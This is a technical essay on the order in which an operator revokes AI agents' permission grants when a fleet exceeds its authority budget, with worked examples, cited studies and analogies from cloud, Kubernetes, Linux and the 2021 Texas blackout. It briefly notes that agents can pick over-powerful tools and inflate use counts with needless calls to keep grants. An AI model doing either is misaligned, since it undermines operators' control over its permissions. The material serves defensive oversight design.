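Rotation replaces an agent's credentials regularly so that stolen copies stop working. The agent gets a new token for the same permission, so rotation doesn't reduce the fleet's total, though operators sometimes defend oldest-first revocation as a form of it. Leases rotate credentials without waiting for an overrun, and a scheduled review of old grants can find stale ones before the operator has to make cuts in a hurry.

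For a fleet that delegates, newest-first is better than oldest-first, provided the operator exempts the safeguards and preserves the original dates. Its advantage comes mostly from the delegation tree, so it shrinks when the owner issues every grant directly. Neither order accounts for how much agents rely on a grant. In the example, newest-first revokes G6 and G7, which the sub-agent used 60 and 90 times in 30 days, but keeps the administer grant, which the orchestrator used six times.

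## Revoke by use: least-used permissions first

A use-based order ranks grants by activity, so agents keep what they work with and lose what they leave idle. An operator can measure activity in three ways:

| Measure | Which grant goes first | What the logs must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Least recently used | The one whose last use is furthest in the past | The date of each grant's last use |
| Least frequently used, or "least-used" | The one with the fewest uses in a set period | A count for each grant over the same period |
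| Never used | Any grant with no uses since its issue | A complete record going back to the issue date |

These measures can select different grants to revoke. Suppose one agent made 200 calls with a grant but stopped three weeks ago, while another has used its grant twice, both times today. Ranking by recency revokes the grant with 200 uses, while a 30-day count revokes the one with two. "Never used" identifies a group of grants without ranking them, and revoking the whole group may not clear the overrun. In the example fleet, only G3 (rollback) could qualify, and a 30-day count can't show whether anyone used it earlier.

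Total counts also make new permissions look less used than they are. Nine uses in three days is a faster pace than 40 in 30 days, so the operator should compare uses per day. The logs may also lack detail. InfoQ (2023) reported that Amazon's tool for finding unused permissions could track individual actions in only about 200 services. For the rest, it could show only whether someone had used the service. Such a log might show that an agent used a storage service, but not whether it ever deleted a file.

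Even a perfect log doesn't show whether an agent needed the permissions it used. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. Such choices make broad permissions look heavily used even when narrower ones would have been enough.

### How much authority goes unused

The argument for revoking the least-used permissions first is that an idle grant takes up budget and gives an attacker something to exploit, while revoking it stops no current work. If most permissions are idle, an operator could clear a large overrun with almost no disruption. Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures to support this premise. Cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more authority than they needed, though the second figure doesn't measure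 use.

In a blog post announcing new features in its identity products, Microsoft (2023) reported that identities used 1% of the permissions granted to them. It also reported that more than 60% of all identities, and 80% of those belonging to software, were completely inactive. But more than half of all identities had every permission to cloud resources, and no identity could use more than a small fraction of those. In a 2024 follow-up, Microsoft counted 51,000 permissions that customers could grant and found 2% of them in use. An identity that held all 51,000 and used 500 would be very active but still use only about 1% of its permissions. The low percentages therefore partly reflect how many permissions exist. The 1% figure is a share of permissions granted, while the 2% figure is a share of permissions available to grant, so they don't show that use doubled in a year.

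The 99.8% comes from an academic paper, *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (2022), in which Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows (automated scripts that build, test or publish software). A workflow could write to its repository by default unless its author restricted it in a permissions field. Only 900 workflows had that field, and the other 99.8% kept the default. The researchers did not log whether any workflow used its write access. They also found their repositories by searching for events that GitHub's automation account had created. This favours workflows that change something, so some of these presumably needed write access.

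The figure is also old, as the data end in July 2021. GitHub introduced finer permissions for workflows only in 2021, and later made read-only access the default for new personal repositories and independent organisations, without changing existing ones (GitHub, 2023). *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows still had no permissions field, but since the change a missing field no longer implies write access.

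*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) compares permissions with needs more directly, and its current version uses data from October 2026. Each workflow contains jobs, and all the steps in a job share its permissions. The researchers counted a job as over-privileged if at least one step held a permission that only another step needed. Of 12,915 jobs, 5,986 (46.3%) were over-privileged. The researchers then ran 39 of the flagged jobs and recorded what each step used. In 38, at least one step left some of the job's permissions unused, but that number fell to 14 when they excluded permission to read public data. In another sample of 42 over-privileged jobs, an average of six steps per job held write access and one needed it.

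These results suggest that broad, shared credentials carry a lot of idle authority. They are weaker evidence about a fleet whose grants each cover one operation on one resource. Agents in the example fleet used seven of the eight grants in the past 30 days. Once an operator has ended grants for finished work and narrowed broad ones, most of the harmless idle authority is gone, so the remaining unused grants are more likely to be safeguards.

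### How cloud providers find unused access

Cloud providers already search customers' logs for unused access, but they mostly leave the removal to the customer. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes a tool that monitors users and roles (sets of permissions that people or programs can take on). It lists unused roles, passwords and access keys, along with unused permissions inside active roles. The tracking period is 90 days by default, but in Security Hub, a related product, it is fixed at 90 days and the analysis repeats every 24 hours. If a role is too broad, AWS drafts a narrower policy to replace it.

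Google Cloud recommends removing a role or replacing it with one with fewer permissions, according to its *Overview of role recommendations*. It never recommends removing a permission that someone has used in the past 90 days. Since people also need permissions they haven't used in that time, it also uses a machine-learning model to predict future needs. Google Cloud warns that a recommendation may still cut off access that someone needs, and tells customers to decide how much of the process they are comfortable automating.

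A review is necessary because a log covers only what has happened so far. One component that Moazen and colleagues tested proposes a code change only if the job has modified files. If no files changed during the observation period, the log would show the component's write permission as unused. Their system merges records from repeated runs, but they still call the resulting policy a proposal for a developer to check.

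They argue that a missing permission creates no security risk, because the system refuses the request and logs it, and the developer can then correct the policy. That is reasonable for a software build that someone can run again, but not for a rollback permission, because a refused rollback leaves the faulty release in place while someone fixes the policy.

Reviewers, too, often can't tell whether an unused permission is still needed. *Is AWS Access Analyzer a Solution for Unused Identities?*, a blog post by the security vendor Sonrai Security, gives the example of an unused role that might be essential for an emergency deployment, and argues that such doubts lead security teams to take no action.

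Parkinson and colleagues automate only part of the decision. The issuer takes back borrowed authority when its lease ends, but if an agent stops using part of its baseline authority, the system proposes to the owner that it be removed. They would also show each agent how much budget its idle borrowed grants are using, so that it can return them early. A fleet operator could review unused grants on a schedule and keep a list of those whose owners have agreed to give them up, since there may be no time to ask during an overrun.

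### Least-used on the example fleet

Without a protected set, the least-used order revokes G3 (rollback), which has not been used, and then G1 (reading the audit log), which has been used twice. The total falls to exactly 20, but the fleet loses both its safeguards while its agents keep deploying software. On the numbers an operator is likely to watch, this is still the best result of any order so far, with no excess removal, no cascade and no interrupted work.

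Ranking by recency also revokes G3 first, because every other grant has at least one use in the past 30 days.

The harm from losing a grant depends on how often agents need it and on what happens if they need it and don't have it. A use count measures only the frequency, so it undervalues emergency permissions, which are valuable but rarely needed. Suppose a fleet has to roll back a release twice a year on average, at random times. The chance that a given 30-day period contains no rollback is e^(−2 × 30/365), or about 85%. It is 61% for 90 days and 14% for a full year. Better releases make the problem worse, because a fleet that rarely ships a faulty one will have an even lower use count for its rollback grant.

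Lengthening the period therefore helps only a little, and the operator has to exempt the protected set. The least-used order then starts with G5, the orchestrator's administer grant, which has six uses. Revoking G5 cascades to G6 and G7, the two busiest grants in the fleet, even though the order is meant to spare busy grants. The three revocations leave a total of 11 and lose 12 in value.

### Count use across the delegation tree

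The orchestrator seldom uses G5 itself, but the sub-agent's work depends on it. The operator can account for this by adding the uses of all derived grants to the original grant's count. G5 then has 6 + 60 + 90 = 156 uses and moves from the front of the list to the back. G4 (payments) is now first with 25 uses, followed by G8 (reading the web) with 30. Revoking those two brings the total to 20 and loses 6.

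The table also shows the larger overrun of 7, with the safeguards exempt in every row:

| Overrun | Order | Revoked | Total left | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Least-used, single grants | G5, and with it G6 and G7 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | Least-used, whole subtrees | G4, G8 | 20 | 6 |
| 4 | Newest-first | G8, G7, G6 | 19 | 7 |
| 7 | Least-used, single grants | G5, and with it G6 and G7 | 11 | 12 |
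| 7 | Least-used, whole subtrees | G4, G8, G2 | 17 | 14 |
| 7 | Newest-first | G8, G7, G6, G5 | 10 | 13 |

With an overrun of 7, counting uses across whole subtrees loses the most work, because it revokes G2 (deployment). G2 is the most valuable grant in the fleet but has fewer than half as many uses as G7, which is worth 2. The order that loses less work can change with the size of the overrun, but these numbers are invented, so we can't tell from them which order loses less in general.

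Subtree counts prevent cascades. A parent's count includes all the uses of each child, so it is never lower than a child's. If the operator revokes the child first in a tie, and no exempt grant derives from a revocable one, every derived grant is revoked before its source. This order holds even if a renewal changes a grant's date, which can disrupt newest-first revocation.

Correcting for new grants can bring the cascades back. Suppose the orchestrator has held a grant for 30 days and used it six times, and a sub-agent has held a derived grant for three days and used it nine times. If the operator divides the combined 15 uses by 30 days, the parent's rate is 0.5 uses a day and the child's is 3, so the operator revokes the parent first, which also revokes the child. The operator should instead calculate each grant's rate separately, then add the rates of all derived grants to the parent's.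 The parent's rate is then 0.2 + 3 = 3.2, so the operator revokes the child first.

Use-based orders are harder to predict than newest-first. The agent that makes payments can count its own calls, but it needs the other agents' counts to work out when G4 is next. A quiet month can also change the result. If agents had deployed software 24 times instead of 40, perhaps because of a holiday, G2 would be revoked first and G4 second, and the loss would rise from 6 to 13. Agents can also raise their own counts by making needless calls.

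### What caches show about idle agents

When agents request revoked grants again, revoking the least recently used grant first has one advantage over revoking the oldest first. It is a stack algorithm, so with equal-sized items it avoids Belady's anomaly, in which adding slots increases misses. On the same 12-request sequence as before, it has 10 misses with three slots and 8 with four.

The more direct evidence about agents also comes from memory management. The software running a language model can store intermediate results from text the model has read in a key-value (KV) cache, so the next call doesn't have to process that text again. Long agent sessions fill this cache quickly, and the software usually makes room by discarding the entries unused for longest.

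Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the lifecycle*, found that the least-recently-used rule suits agents badly. They replayed recorded tasks from three coding agents, including two in production at a large cloud provider, and kept the original delays for tool calls. On one production workload at the highest load, only 10.2% of the input text was in the cache under the least-recently-used rule, compared with 49.5% under KVTether, the system they propose. At the lowest load the gap was much smaller, 60.0% against 71.9%.

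The rule fails because an agent waiting for a tool is idle just before it returns. In that workload, 87.5% of reuse came two to four seconds after the software had stored the entry. An agent that has waited three seconds is therefore likely to return before one that has just paused, yet the rule removes its entries first. Across the three workloads, 71–95% of evictions removed an entry that the agents would need sooner than one the rule kept.

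KVTether discards the most recently paused entries first, but this reversal explains only part of its advantage. The agent software also signals which text an agent has dropped for good, and KVTether clears those entries before any that an agent may still need. When Fu and colleagues turned off these signals but kept the reversed order, the hit rate on one workload was 20.8%, below the ordinary rule's 36.1%, because the cache kept useless old entries and discarded useful new ones.

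Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RR-Evict* that removing the least recently used cache entries first does harm by concentrating the losses on one agent. Each new call by an agent refreshes its whole cached history at once, so all its entries have nearly the same last-use time. Once that agent has been idle the longest, this method removes nearly everything it has before moving on to another. Their alternative takes a small piece from each idle agent in turn.

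Suppose n agents have histories of equal size, a share s of them are idle, and the cache has room for m histories. If the active agents' histories fit but not everyone's do, the share of idle history that has to go is

q = (n − m) / (n × s)

With ten agents, half of them idle, and room for eight histories, q is 2/5. The usual rule removes the whole history of two idle agents, while taking turns removes 40% of each idle agent's history. Both remove the same amount on average, but with taking turns no agent has to start from nothing. In tests on banking conversations, taking turns cut the 99th-percentile wait for a first response by up to 75.4%. The reduction was up to 46.9% against a version of the usual rule that also cleared the histories of finished agents. Pan and colleagues tested only fairly short pauses and histories held in GPU memory.

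A permission can sit idle while the task that needs it is still unfinished. An orchestrator may not use G5 for days while its sub-agent works, and revoking G5 for inactivity would end the work the orchestrator is waiting for. Dating each grant by the latest use anywhere in its subtree fixes that case, but it doesn't help an agent that is waiting for a person's approval. The agent's recorded state is better evidence of whether a task has finished. A trusted signal that a task has ended, like those PORTICO uses, does for a grant what KVTether's signals do for a cache entry.

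The percentages themselves don't apply to permissions. These agents paused for seconds, which a 30-day count would hardly register. Wrongly revoking a permission is also harder to undo than wrongly discarding a cache entry. Software can rebuild the entry by processing the text again, but an agent that loses a grant has to wait for the issuer, which may have frozen new grants.

Revoking the most recently used grants first would also be dangerous, since an agent may still be using them. KVTether discards entries in active use only after it has run out of finished and paused ones.

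Revoking permissions from each agent in turn also works poorly, because a partial set of permissions may be useless, whereas a partial history still saves an agent some work. For example, an agent that can read a repository but no longer write to it can't finish a repair. Removing one necessary grant from each of five agents could stop five tasks, while removing five grants from one agent would stop only one.

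## Revoke by priority, by risk or by least loss

Issue dates and use counts don't show what a grant is for, so an operator who wants the revocation order to reflect that has to judge how important the work is, how much damage the grant could do, or how much the fleet would lose without it.

### Declared priority

In a priority order, the owner ranks the fleet's work in advance and the operator revokes the lowest-ranked grants first. Kubernetes, the cluster software, combines such a ranking with a check on who is using more than they asked for. On each machine, a program called the kubelet watches for shortages of memory and disk space. If it can't free enough in other ways, it shuts down pods, the groups of containers in which applications run. Each pod can request an amount of memory when it is set up. According to Kubernetes' *Node-pressure Eviction*, the kubelet then chooses pods in this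 order:

1. Pods that use more than they requested go first. Among these, the lowest priority goes first, and between pods of equal priority, the one furthest above its request.
2. Pods that stay within their requests go last, again starting with the lowest priority.

The kubelet therefore evicts a high-priority pod that exceeds its request before a low-priority pod that doesn't. Some resources, such as process IDs, have no requests, so the kubelet uses priority alone for those.

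Agents don't make such requests, but a share of the budget for each line of delegation could serve the same purpose. Suppose the operator of the example fleet gives 10 units to the orchestrator's line, which holds 13, and 10 to the rest of the fleet, which holds 11. Revoking G6 (writing to the repository) and G8 (reading the web) brings both within their shares and loses 5. Kubernetes shuts down whole pods, so the equivalent here would be to revoke everything in the orchestrator's line, which loses 12. If the shares were instead 13 units for the orchestrator's line and 7 for the rest, the operator would have to revoke G4 (payments) and G8.

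Uber's databases rank requests in six tiers. *How Uber Conquered Database Overload* (Vaidya, Deshpande and Ma, 2026) explains that the company's earlier software dropped requests during an overload without regard to their importance, so customers suffered along with background jobs. Its replacement, Cinnamon, drops the least critical tier first. Tier 0 is for a few critical infrastructure services, tier 1 for the most important user requests, and tier 5 for the least critical work. If a request has no tier, Cinnamon assigns one based on the service that sent it.

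Under overload, Uber's databases handled 5,400 requests a second with Cinnamon, compared with 3,000 with token-bucket limiters, which give each caller an allowance that refills at a fixed rate. The 99th-percentile time for one type of write fell from 3.1 seconds to 1.0. Vaidya and colleagues credit these gains to Cinnamon's controller, which continually adjusts how much traffic it rejects, so the figures don't show how much the tiers contributed.

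Copying Uber's tiers could also endanger a fleet's safeguards. Many of Uber's overloads came from background jobs, which it ranks low because no customer is waiting for them. Reading an audit log is background work too, so an operator who applied the same reasoning would rank G1 near the bottom.

Tiers also leave ties, and with few tiers and many grants, the tie-break determines much of what is revoked. Suppose the owner of the example fleet puts deployment and payments in the top tier, the three repository grants in the middle and reading the web at the bottom. The operator revokes G8 and still needs 3 units from the middle tier. Revoking the newest grants there removes G7 and G6, for a total loss of 7. Revoking the largest removes G5 and its cascade, for a loss of 13. Revoking the least valuable grant that frees at least 3 units removes only G6, for a loss of 5.

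A parent grant also needs a priority at least as high as that of any grant derived from it. Otherwise, an owner who ranks the sub-agent's write access above the orchestrator's admin access will lose both when the operator revokes G5. Owners may also inflate their priorities, which is a problem for any revocation order that relies on what owners declare.

### A priority list that left out the gas supply

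In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations across Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered local utilities to cut off customers to prevent a complete blackout. The cuts lasted nearly three days and reached 20,000 megawatts.

The utilities' plans spared critical customers, such as hospitals and police stations. But many Texan power stations burn natural gas, and the wells and plants that supply it need electricity. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a report by staff of FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards, found that most of the gas production and processing facilities surveyed had no protection from the cuts. Utilities cut power to some of them, which reduced the fuel reaching power stations and worsened the shortage the cuts were meant to relieve.

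Nobody knows how much this contributed. Freezing and other weather effects caused 58% of the fall in gas production, and loss of power caused 23.5%. The 23.5% includes outages caused by the storm itself, which FERC and NERC could not separate from the deliberate cuts. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems, 60% had failed or lost output before the first cut, so the omission worsened a crisis that had already begun.

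The gas facilities were missing mainly because the utilities relied on gas companies to identify themselves by filling in a form. The Texas Tribune reported that some companies failed to do so or didn't know the form existed. According to its article *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts* (2021), officials asked Oncor, the utility serving the state's most productive oil and gas basin, to restore power during the storm to dozens of facilities that weren't on its critical list. FERC and NERC add that the form's instructions excluded "field services", a category that usually includes gas producers. At least one producer had also enrolled some of its facilities in a programme that let ERCOT switch them off when power was short.

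Responsibility was also divided, and still is. ERCOT, the grid operator, decides how much power to cut, and the utilities decide which customers lose it. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Load Shed* (2024) tells customers that the operator doesn't know where the critical ones are.

The example fleet could fail in the same way. Suppose the rollback software uses G7 to fetch the previous release from the repository. The register lists G7 as an ordinary read grant, and newest-first would revoke it to clear the overrun of 4. G3 would remain in the protected set, but the rollback would fail. The delegation tree doesn't show this dependency, because G3 isn't derived from G7.

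### Building the protected set

The Texas case suggests a method for building the protected set, though its evidence comes from a power grid and no one has tested the method on agents:

1. **Start with functions.** List what people must be able to do when something goes wrong, such as see what the agents did, undo a deployment, and revoke or restore a grant.
2. **Trace what each function uses.** Perform it in a test environment and record every grant, credential and service involved. Then trace what those depend on, and continue until nothing new appears. After the storm, Texas set up a committee to map its electricity supply chain and update the map every year.
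3. **Give one party the list.** The operator should compile it instead of waiting for owners to apply, and the software that revokes grants should check it before every removal.
4. **Check grants that owners have volunteered.** An owner may agree to give up a grant without knowing that a safeguard needs it. For the same reason, FERC and NERC recommend keeping critical gas facilities out of programmes that switch customers off.
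5. **Protect only safeguards that work.** Texas now allows gas facilities to be classed as critical only if they are prepared to operate in a weather emergency. If the rollback procedure is broken, protecting G3 uses 3 units of budget for nothing.
6. **Rehearse.** Revoke every unprotected grant in a copy of the fleet, then try a rollback. Texas requires at least one load-shedding drill each summer and winter.

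In the example, tracing the rollback would add G7 to the protected set. The operator should also re-root G7 so that it survives if the orchestrator loses G5. This raises the protected weight from 4 to 5 without changing the fleet's total.

### How large the protected set can grow

Let T be the fleet's total weight, B its budget and P the weight of the protected set. Automatic revocation must free T − B but can free at most T − P, so it can succeed only if P is at most B. With G7 protected, the example fleet could meet any budget of 5 or more.

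The operator can lose any choice about what to revoke well before that limit. Suppose the owners of deployment, payments and the orchestrator persuade the operator that their grants are essential too. Protecting G2, G4 and G5 raises P to 20, exactly the budget. Only G6 and G8 are left, and together they weigh 4, so both must be revoked, whatever the order. To clear an overrun of 5, a person would have to override the list.

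Texas came close to this position. Its rules reserve at least 25% of the load for automatic disconnection if the grid becomes unstable, and also exempt critical customers. ERCOT ordered cuts of 14–28%, and the utilities struggled to rotate them among the remaining customers. If critical customers were, for example, 30% of the load, the utilities would have had 45% to choose from, and a 28% cut would have left each of those customers without power about 62% of the time. In practice, the utilities also had to cut circuits from the automatic reserve, which left less protection against further instability.

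Adding the gas facilities made the critical list even longer, so Texas had to rank what was on it. The Public Utility Commission of Texas suggests three tiers in its *Guidance Document for Power Delivery and Restoration During Energy Emergencies*. The first includes pipelines that feed power stations directly and wells producing at least 5 million cubic feet of gas a day. The third includes wells producing less than 250,000 cubic feet a day. The commission warns that critical status doesn't guarantee an uninterrupted supply.

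A large protected set thus becomes another priority list. A fleet operator can avoid this by exempting only the safeguards and what they need, and putting other important work in the top tier, where its permissions can still be revoked if the overrun is large enough. The exempt weight should not exceed the lowest budget the owner might impose. If the owner might halve the example fleet's budget after an incident, P should be at most 10.

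If the budget falls below P anyway, a person has to decide which safeguards to give up. The safest way is to first stop the activity that a safeguard covers. The fleet needs G3 only while it has deployments that might need undoing, so the operator could revoke G2, wait until the last release is known to be sound, and then revoke G3. This frees 6 units.

### Largest grant first

Revoking by risk removes the most dangerous authority first. The simplest version ranks grants by weight. In the example fleet, the operator revokes G5, which weighs 9, and this also revokes G6 and G7. The total falls to 11, and the lost work is 12.

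This order removes a lot of authority with one decision, but it overshoots. The fleet needed to lose 4 units and lost 13. The result is the same for any overrun from 1 to 13 units, so the orchestrator is always the next to lose permissions, even when revoking G8 alone would be enough.

Linux follows a similar rule when a computer runs out of memory. The kernel's out-of-memory killer gives each process a score and ends the one with the highest. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)*, the score runs from 0 to 1,000 and roughly measures the share of the available memory that the process uses. A process using half of it scores 500.

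Other factors in an earlier version of the score included how many processes a process had started, which raised its score, and how long it had run, which lowered it (Linux man-pages, *proc_pid_oom_score(5)*). Lowering the score of long-running processes favoured incumbents, as newest-first does. David Rientjes removed such factors when he rewrote the score. He explained in the change note, the Linux kernel's *oom*, that he aimed to make it as simple and predictable as possible while freeing the most memory.

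Administrators can add an adjustment of between −1,000 and 1,000 to the score. An adjustment of −500 discounts half of the available memory, and −1,000 exempts the process altogether. Kubernetes uses these adjustments so heavily that size often stops mattering. Suppose three containers share a machine:

| Container | Memory used | Score from size | Kubernetes' adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
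| Its pod requested no memory | 2% | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| It requested 25% of the machine's memory | 10% | 100 | 750 | 850 |
| Its pod has guaranteed resources | 40% | 400 | −997 | −597 |

Linux would kill the smallest container first, even though that frees the least memory. A fleet operator who revokes the largest grants first but discounts important ones should expect the same effect, since large discounts turn the size order into a priority order.

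Linux also has a better reason to overshoot, because the computer may be about to fail and ending one large process avoids having to end another moments later. An overrun is seldom that urgent unless the operator suspects that someone has hijacked an agent. Largest-first is more useful as an order for reviewing grants, because narrowing the largest, such as G5, frees the most weight.

Weight is also an incomplete measure of risk because it leaves out how likely anyone is to misuse a grant. Suppose the agent that makes payments also reads the open web, and the operator judges it five times as likely to be hijacked as the orchestrator. Multiplying weight by relative likelihood gives G4 a score of 15 and G5 a score of 9, so the operator would revoke payments first. But revoking G8 would remove the agent's exposure to the web and lower G4's score to 3. The operator therefore has to recalculate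 a ranking by risk after every removal, and the best first step may be to revoke a grant whose own score is low.

### Least loss

The operator can also look for the set of grants that clears the overrun while losing the least work. This is a version of the minimum knapsack problem, which asks for the cheapest set of items whose total size reaches a given threshold. Let D be the overrun, wᵢ the weight of grant i and vᵢ its value. Let xᵢ be 1 if the operator revokes grant i and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

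minimise Σ vᵢxᵢ

subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ D

and x(parent) ≤ x(child) for every derived grant,

with xᵢ = 0 for every protected grant. The last inequality represents the cascade, since revoking a parent forces the revocation of its children.

For the example fleet, with only G1 and G3 protected, revoking G6 and G8 gives the smallest loss. It frees exactly 4 units with a loss of 5, compared with 7 for newest-first and 6 for least-used with subtree counts. When the overrun is 7, the best set is G4, G6 and G8, with a loss of 10, compared with 13 for newest-first and 14 for least-used. No other order can give a smaller loss, because this method picks the set that minimises it.

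Revoking the subtree with the lowest value per unit of weight can lose more value than necessary. G5's subtree has a value of 12 and a weight of 13, or 0.92 per unit, compared with 1 for G8 and 1.33 for G6. An operator who ranks by this ratio would therefore revoke G5's subtree and lose 12, more than twice the minimum. Revoking the subtree gives the lowest loss per unit needed only if the operator needs all 13 units.

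Johnson and Niemi (1983), in *On Knapsacks, Partitions, and a New Dynamic Programming Technique for Trees*, studied the same problem in terms of what to keep instead of what to revoke. The goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit when an item can be kept only if its parent is. They noted that this is NP-complete even on a tree, but showed that dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller versions of the problem, solves it exactly in time that depends on the size of the numbers involved.

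Here is a simple way to do it. List the unprotected grants so that each parent comes immediately before all the grants derived from it. Let F(i, c) be the greatest value that the operator can keep from grant i onwards with c units of budget left. Then F(i, c) is the larger of

- vᵢ + F(i + 1, c − wᵢ), if the operator keeps grant i and it fits
- F(j, c), if the operator revokes it, where j is the next grant outside i's subtree.

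The example has six unprotected grants and 16 units of budget left for them, so the table has about a hundred entries. A fleet with 1,000 grants and a budget of 5,000 units would need about five million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. The problem's theoretical difficulty therefore hardly matters when the weights are small whole numbers.

Approximations are useful when the weights are very large or finely graded, but a method guaranteed to keep close to the most value possible can lose much more than necessary. Johnson and Niemi's method can come within any chosen percentage of the most value that can be kept. In the example, the best choice keeps 21 of the 26 units of unprotected value. A method guaranteed to keep 90% of that could keep 19 and lose 7 instead of 5, which is 40% more. The gap grows with the fleet. If the fleet's work is worth 1,000 and the smallest possible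 loss is 10, a method within 1% of the best value kept could lose almost 20.

Methods that guarantee a limit on the loss itself avoid that trap. According to *A Primal-Dual Approximation Algorithm for Min-Sum Single-Machine Scheduling Problems* (2016), a method by Carr and colleagues never loses more than twice the minimum when there are no cascades. For fleets with cascades, *Primal–Dual Algorithms for Precedence Constrained Covering Problems* (McCormick, Peis, Verschae and colleagues, 2017) gives a method that limits the loss to the minimum multiplied by the width, which is the largest number of items that don't depend on one another. The example fleet has a width of 5 (G2, G4, G6, G7 and G8), so the guarantee allows a loss of five times the minimum, or 25 out of a possible 26. The method may do much better in practice, but the guarantee is of little use to a fleet with many independent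 grants.

McCormick and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum for every pattern of dependence. The problem is easier when grants form a tree, but a fleet's grants would not form one if some needed several parents at once, such as payments that require approval from both finance and operations.

Even an exact solution depends on accurate values. If the sub-agent's writing were worth 6 instead of 4, the best set for an overrun of 4 would be G4 and G8, and the fleet would stop making payments. The formula also adds values as if each grant's work were independent, so it can miss a dependency, as the list did in Texas. If the agents deploy only what the sub-agent writes, revoking G6 leaves G2 with nothing to deploy, and the loss from revoking G6 and G8 is 13 instead of 5.

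### The price in predictability

The least-loss set can change abruptly as the overrun grows. The table compares it with a fixed list, which ranks grants by their own value per unit of weight but always places children before their parent. For this fleet, the order is G8, G6, G4, G7, G5, G2.

| Overrun | Least-loss set | Work lost | Fixed list revokes | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G8 | 1 | G8 | 1 |
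| 2 | G7, G8 | 3 | G8, G6 | 5 |
| 3 | G6 | 4 | G8, G6 | 5 |
| 4 | G6, G8 | 5 | G8, G6 | 5 |
| 5 | G6, G7, G8 | 7 | G8, G6, G4 | 10 |
| 6 | G4, G6 | 9 | G8, G6, G4 | 10 |
| 7 | G4, G6, G8 | 10 | G8, G6, G4 | 10 |

If the overrun grows from 2 to 3 while the operator is at work, the least-loss order restores G7 and G8 and revokes G6 alone. At 4, it revokes G8 again. An agent that reads the web would lose access, regain it and lose it again as the overrun rose from 2 to 4. The fixed list never restores a grant as the overrun grows, and its loss stays within 3 units of the minimum up to an overrun of 8. At 9, its loss is 6 units above the minimum, because the list has already revoked G8 and G4 when it reaches G5, while the least-loss order revokes only G5's subtree.

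Changes in the fleet can have a similar effect. *Average sensitivity of the Knapsack Problem* (Kumabe and Yoshida, 2024) gives an example in which deleting one item changes the status of many others. A knapsack has a weight limit of 1, and the available items are ten large ones that each weigh 0.1 and are worth 0.1, and ten small ones that each weigh 0.01 and are worth 0.001. The best choice is the ten large items, which fill the knapsack exactly. Deleting one of them makes room for all ten small items, so eleven items change status. With k items of each kind, the number is k + 1, so the disruption has no upper limit as k grows.

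They prove that accepting slightly less value prevents this. A method can keep at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best value while making, on average, only about 1/ε changes after a deletion, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, however many items there are. No method with the same guarantee can do substantially better.

When every item is small, their method picks a random limit between 1 − ε and 1, where 1 is the true limit. It then keeps items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until the next would exceed the random limit. Because the limit is random, it seldom falls where deleting one item would let in many small ones. A fleet using this method would aim for a total slightly below its budget. However, the proof doesn't cover cascades, and its guarantee covers only the value kept, so the loss could again rise by a much larger percentage.

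### Adding forbidden combinations

Suppose the owner forbids the fleet from combining reading the open web with making payments. For an overrun of 3, the least-loss set to revoke is G6, which leaves both permissions in place.

The operator can add a constraint for each forbidden set F that the fleet currently holds:

Σ xᵢ ≥ 1, summed over the grants in F

This requires the operator to revoke at least one member of every set, which is a hitting-set problem. For the web and payments, the constraint is x₄ + x₈ ≥ 1. With an overrun of 3, it raises the minimum loss from 4 to 5, which the operator can achieve by revoking either G4 alone or both G6 and G8. With an overrun of 4, the constraint doesn't raise the minimum loss, because the lowest-loss choice already includes G8.

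A simple approximation works well for breaking up combinations, but not when the weight constraint also applies. Koufogiannakis and Young (2012) describe a greedy method whose loss is at most Δ times the minimum, where Δ is the largest number of items in any one constraint. For rules about three properties, with one grant supplying each, Δ is 3. The method also allows for overlapping losses, so it can count a cascade correctly. But the weight constraint involves every unprotected grant, so adding it raises Δ from 3 to the size of the fleet and makes the guarantee almost useless.

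An exact method is practical when the fleet holds only a few forbidden sets. The operator picks one grant to revoke from each set, uses the dynamic programme to find the best set of revocations that includes those picks, and repeats this for every combination of picks. Five sets of three grants require at most 3⁵ = 243 runs. If a forbidden set contains only protected grants, no automatic choice can satisfy the constraint, so a person has to decide whether to override the safeguard or the rule.

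## Carry out the revocation and restore access

A revocation order determines which grants the fleet loses, but the operator does not have to withdraw them in that order. To clear the example fleet's overrun of 4 under newest-first, the operator revokes G8 (reading the web), G7 (reading the repository) and G6 (writing to the repository). If the operator withdraws G7 before G6, the sub-agent can still write to the repository after losing read access, so it may overwrite a file without being able to check the result. Withdrawing G6 before G7 avoids this, and the fleet loses the same three grants.

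### Withdraw the effect before the safeguard

The danger is greater if a person has agreed to give up both G2 (deployment) and G3 (rollback). Agents deploy software about once every 18 hours, so if the operator revokes G3 a day before G2, the fleet will probably release at least one version that nobody can roll back.

The general rule is to withdraw the power to cause an effect before the power to observe or undo it. Here, a fleet is safe if agents or people can observe and undo every kind of effect that agents can still cause. If the fleet is safe now and will be safe once the operator has finished, this order also keeps it safe in between. While the operator is withdrawing the grants that let agents cause effects, every safeguard remains in place. Once those grants are gone, agents can cause only the effects they are meant to keep causing, and the operator will not withdraw the safeguards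 for those effects.

Some grants undo the effects of other grants but also have effects of their own. A rollback reverses a deployment, but it also changes live software, so someone needs the audit log to check it. The operator can draw an arrow from each grant to the grants that observe or undo its effects, then withdraw the grants in the order the arrows point. Here that order is G2 (deployment), G3 (rollback), then G1 (audit log access). If the arrows form a circle, the operator can pause the agents and withdraw those grants together.

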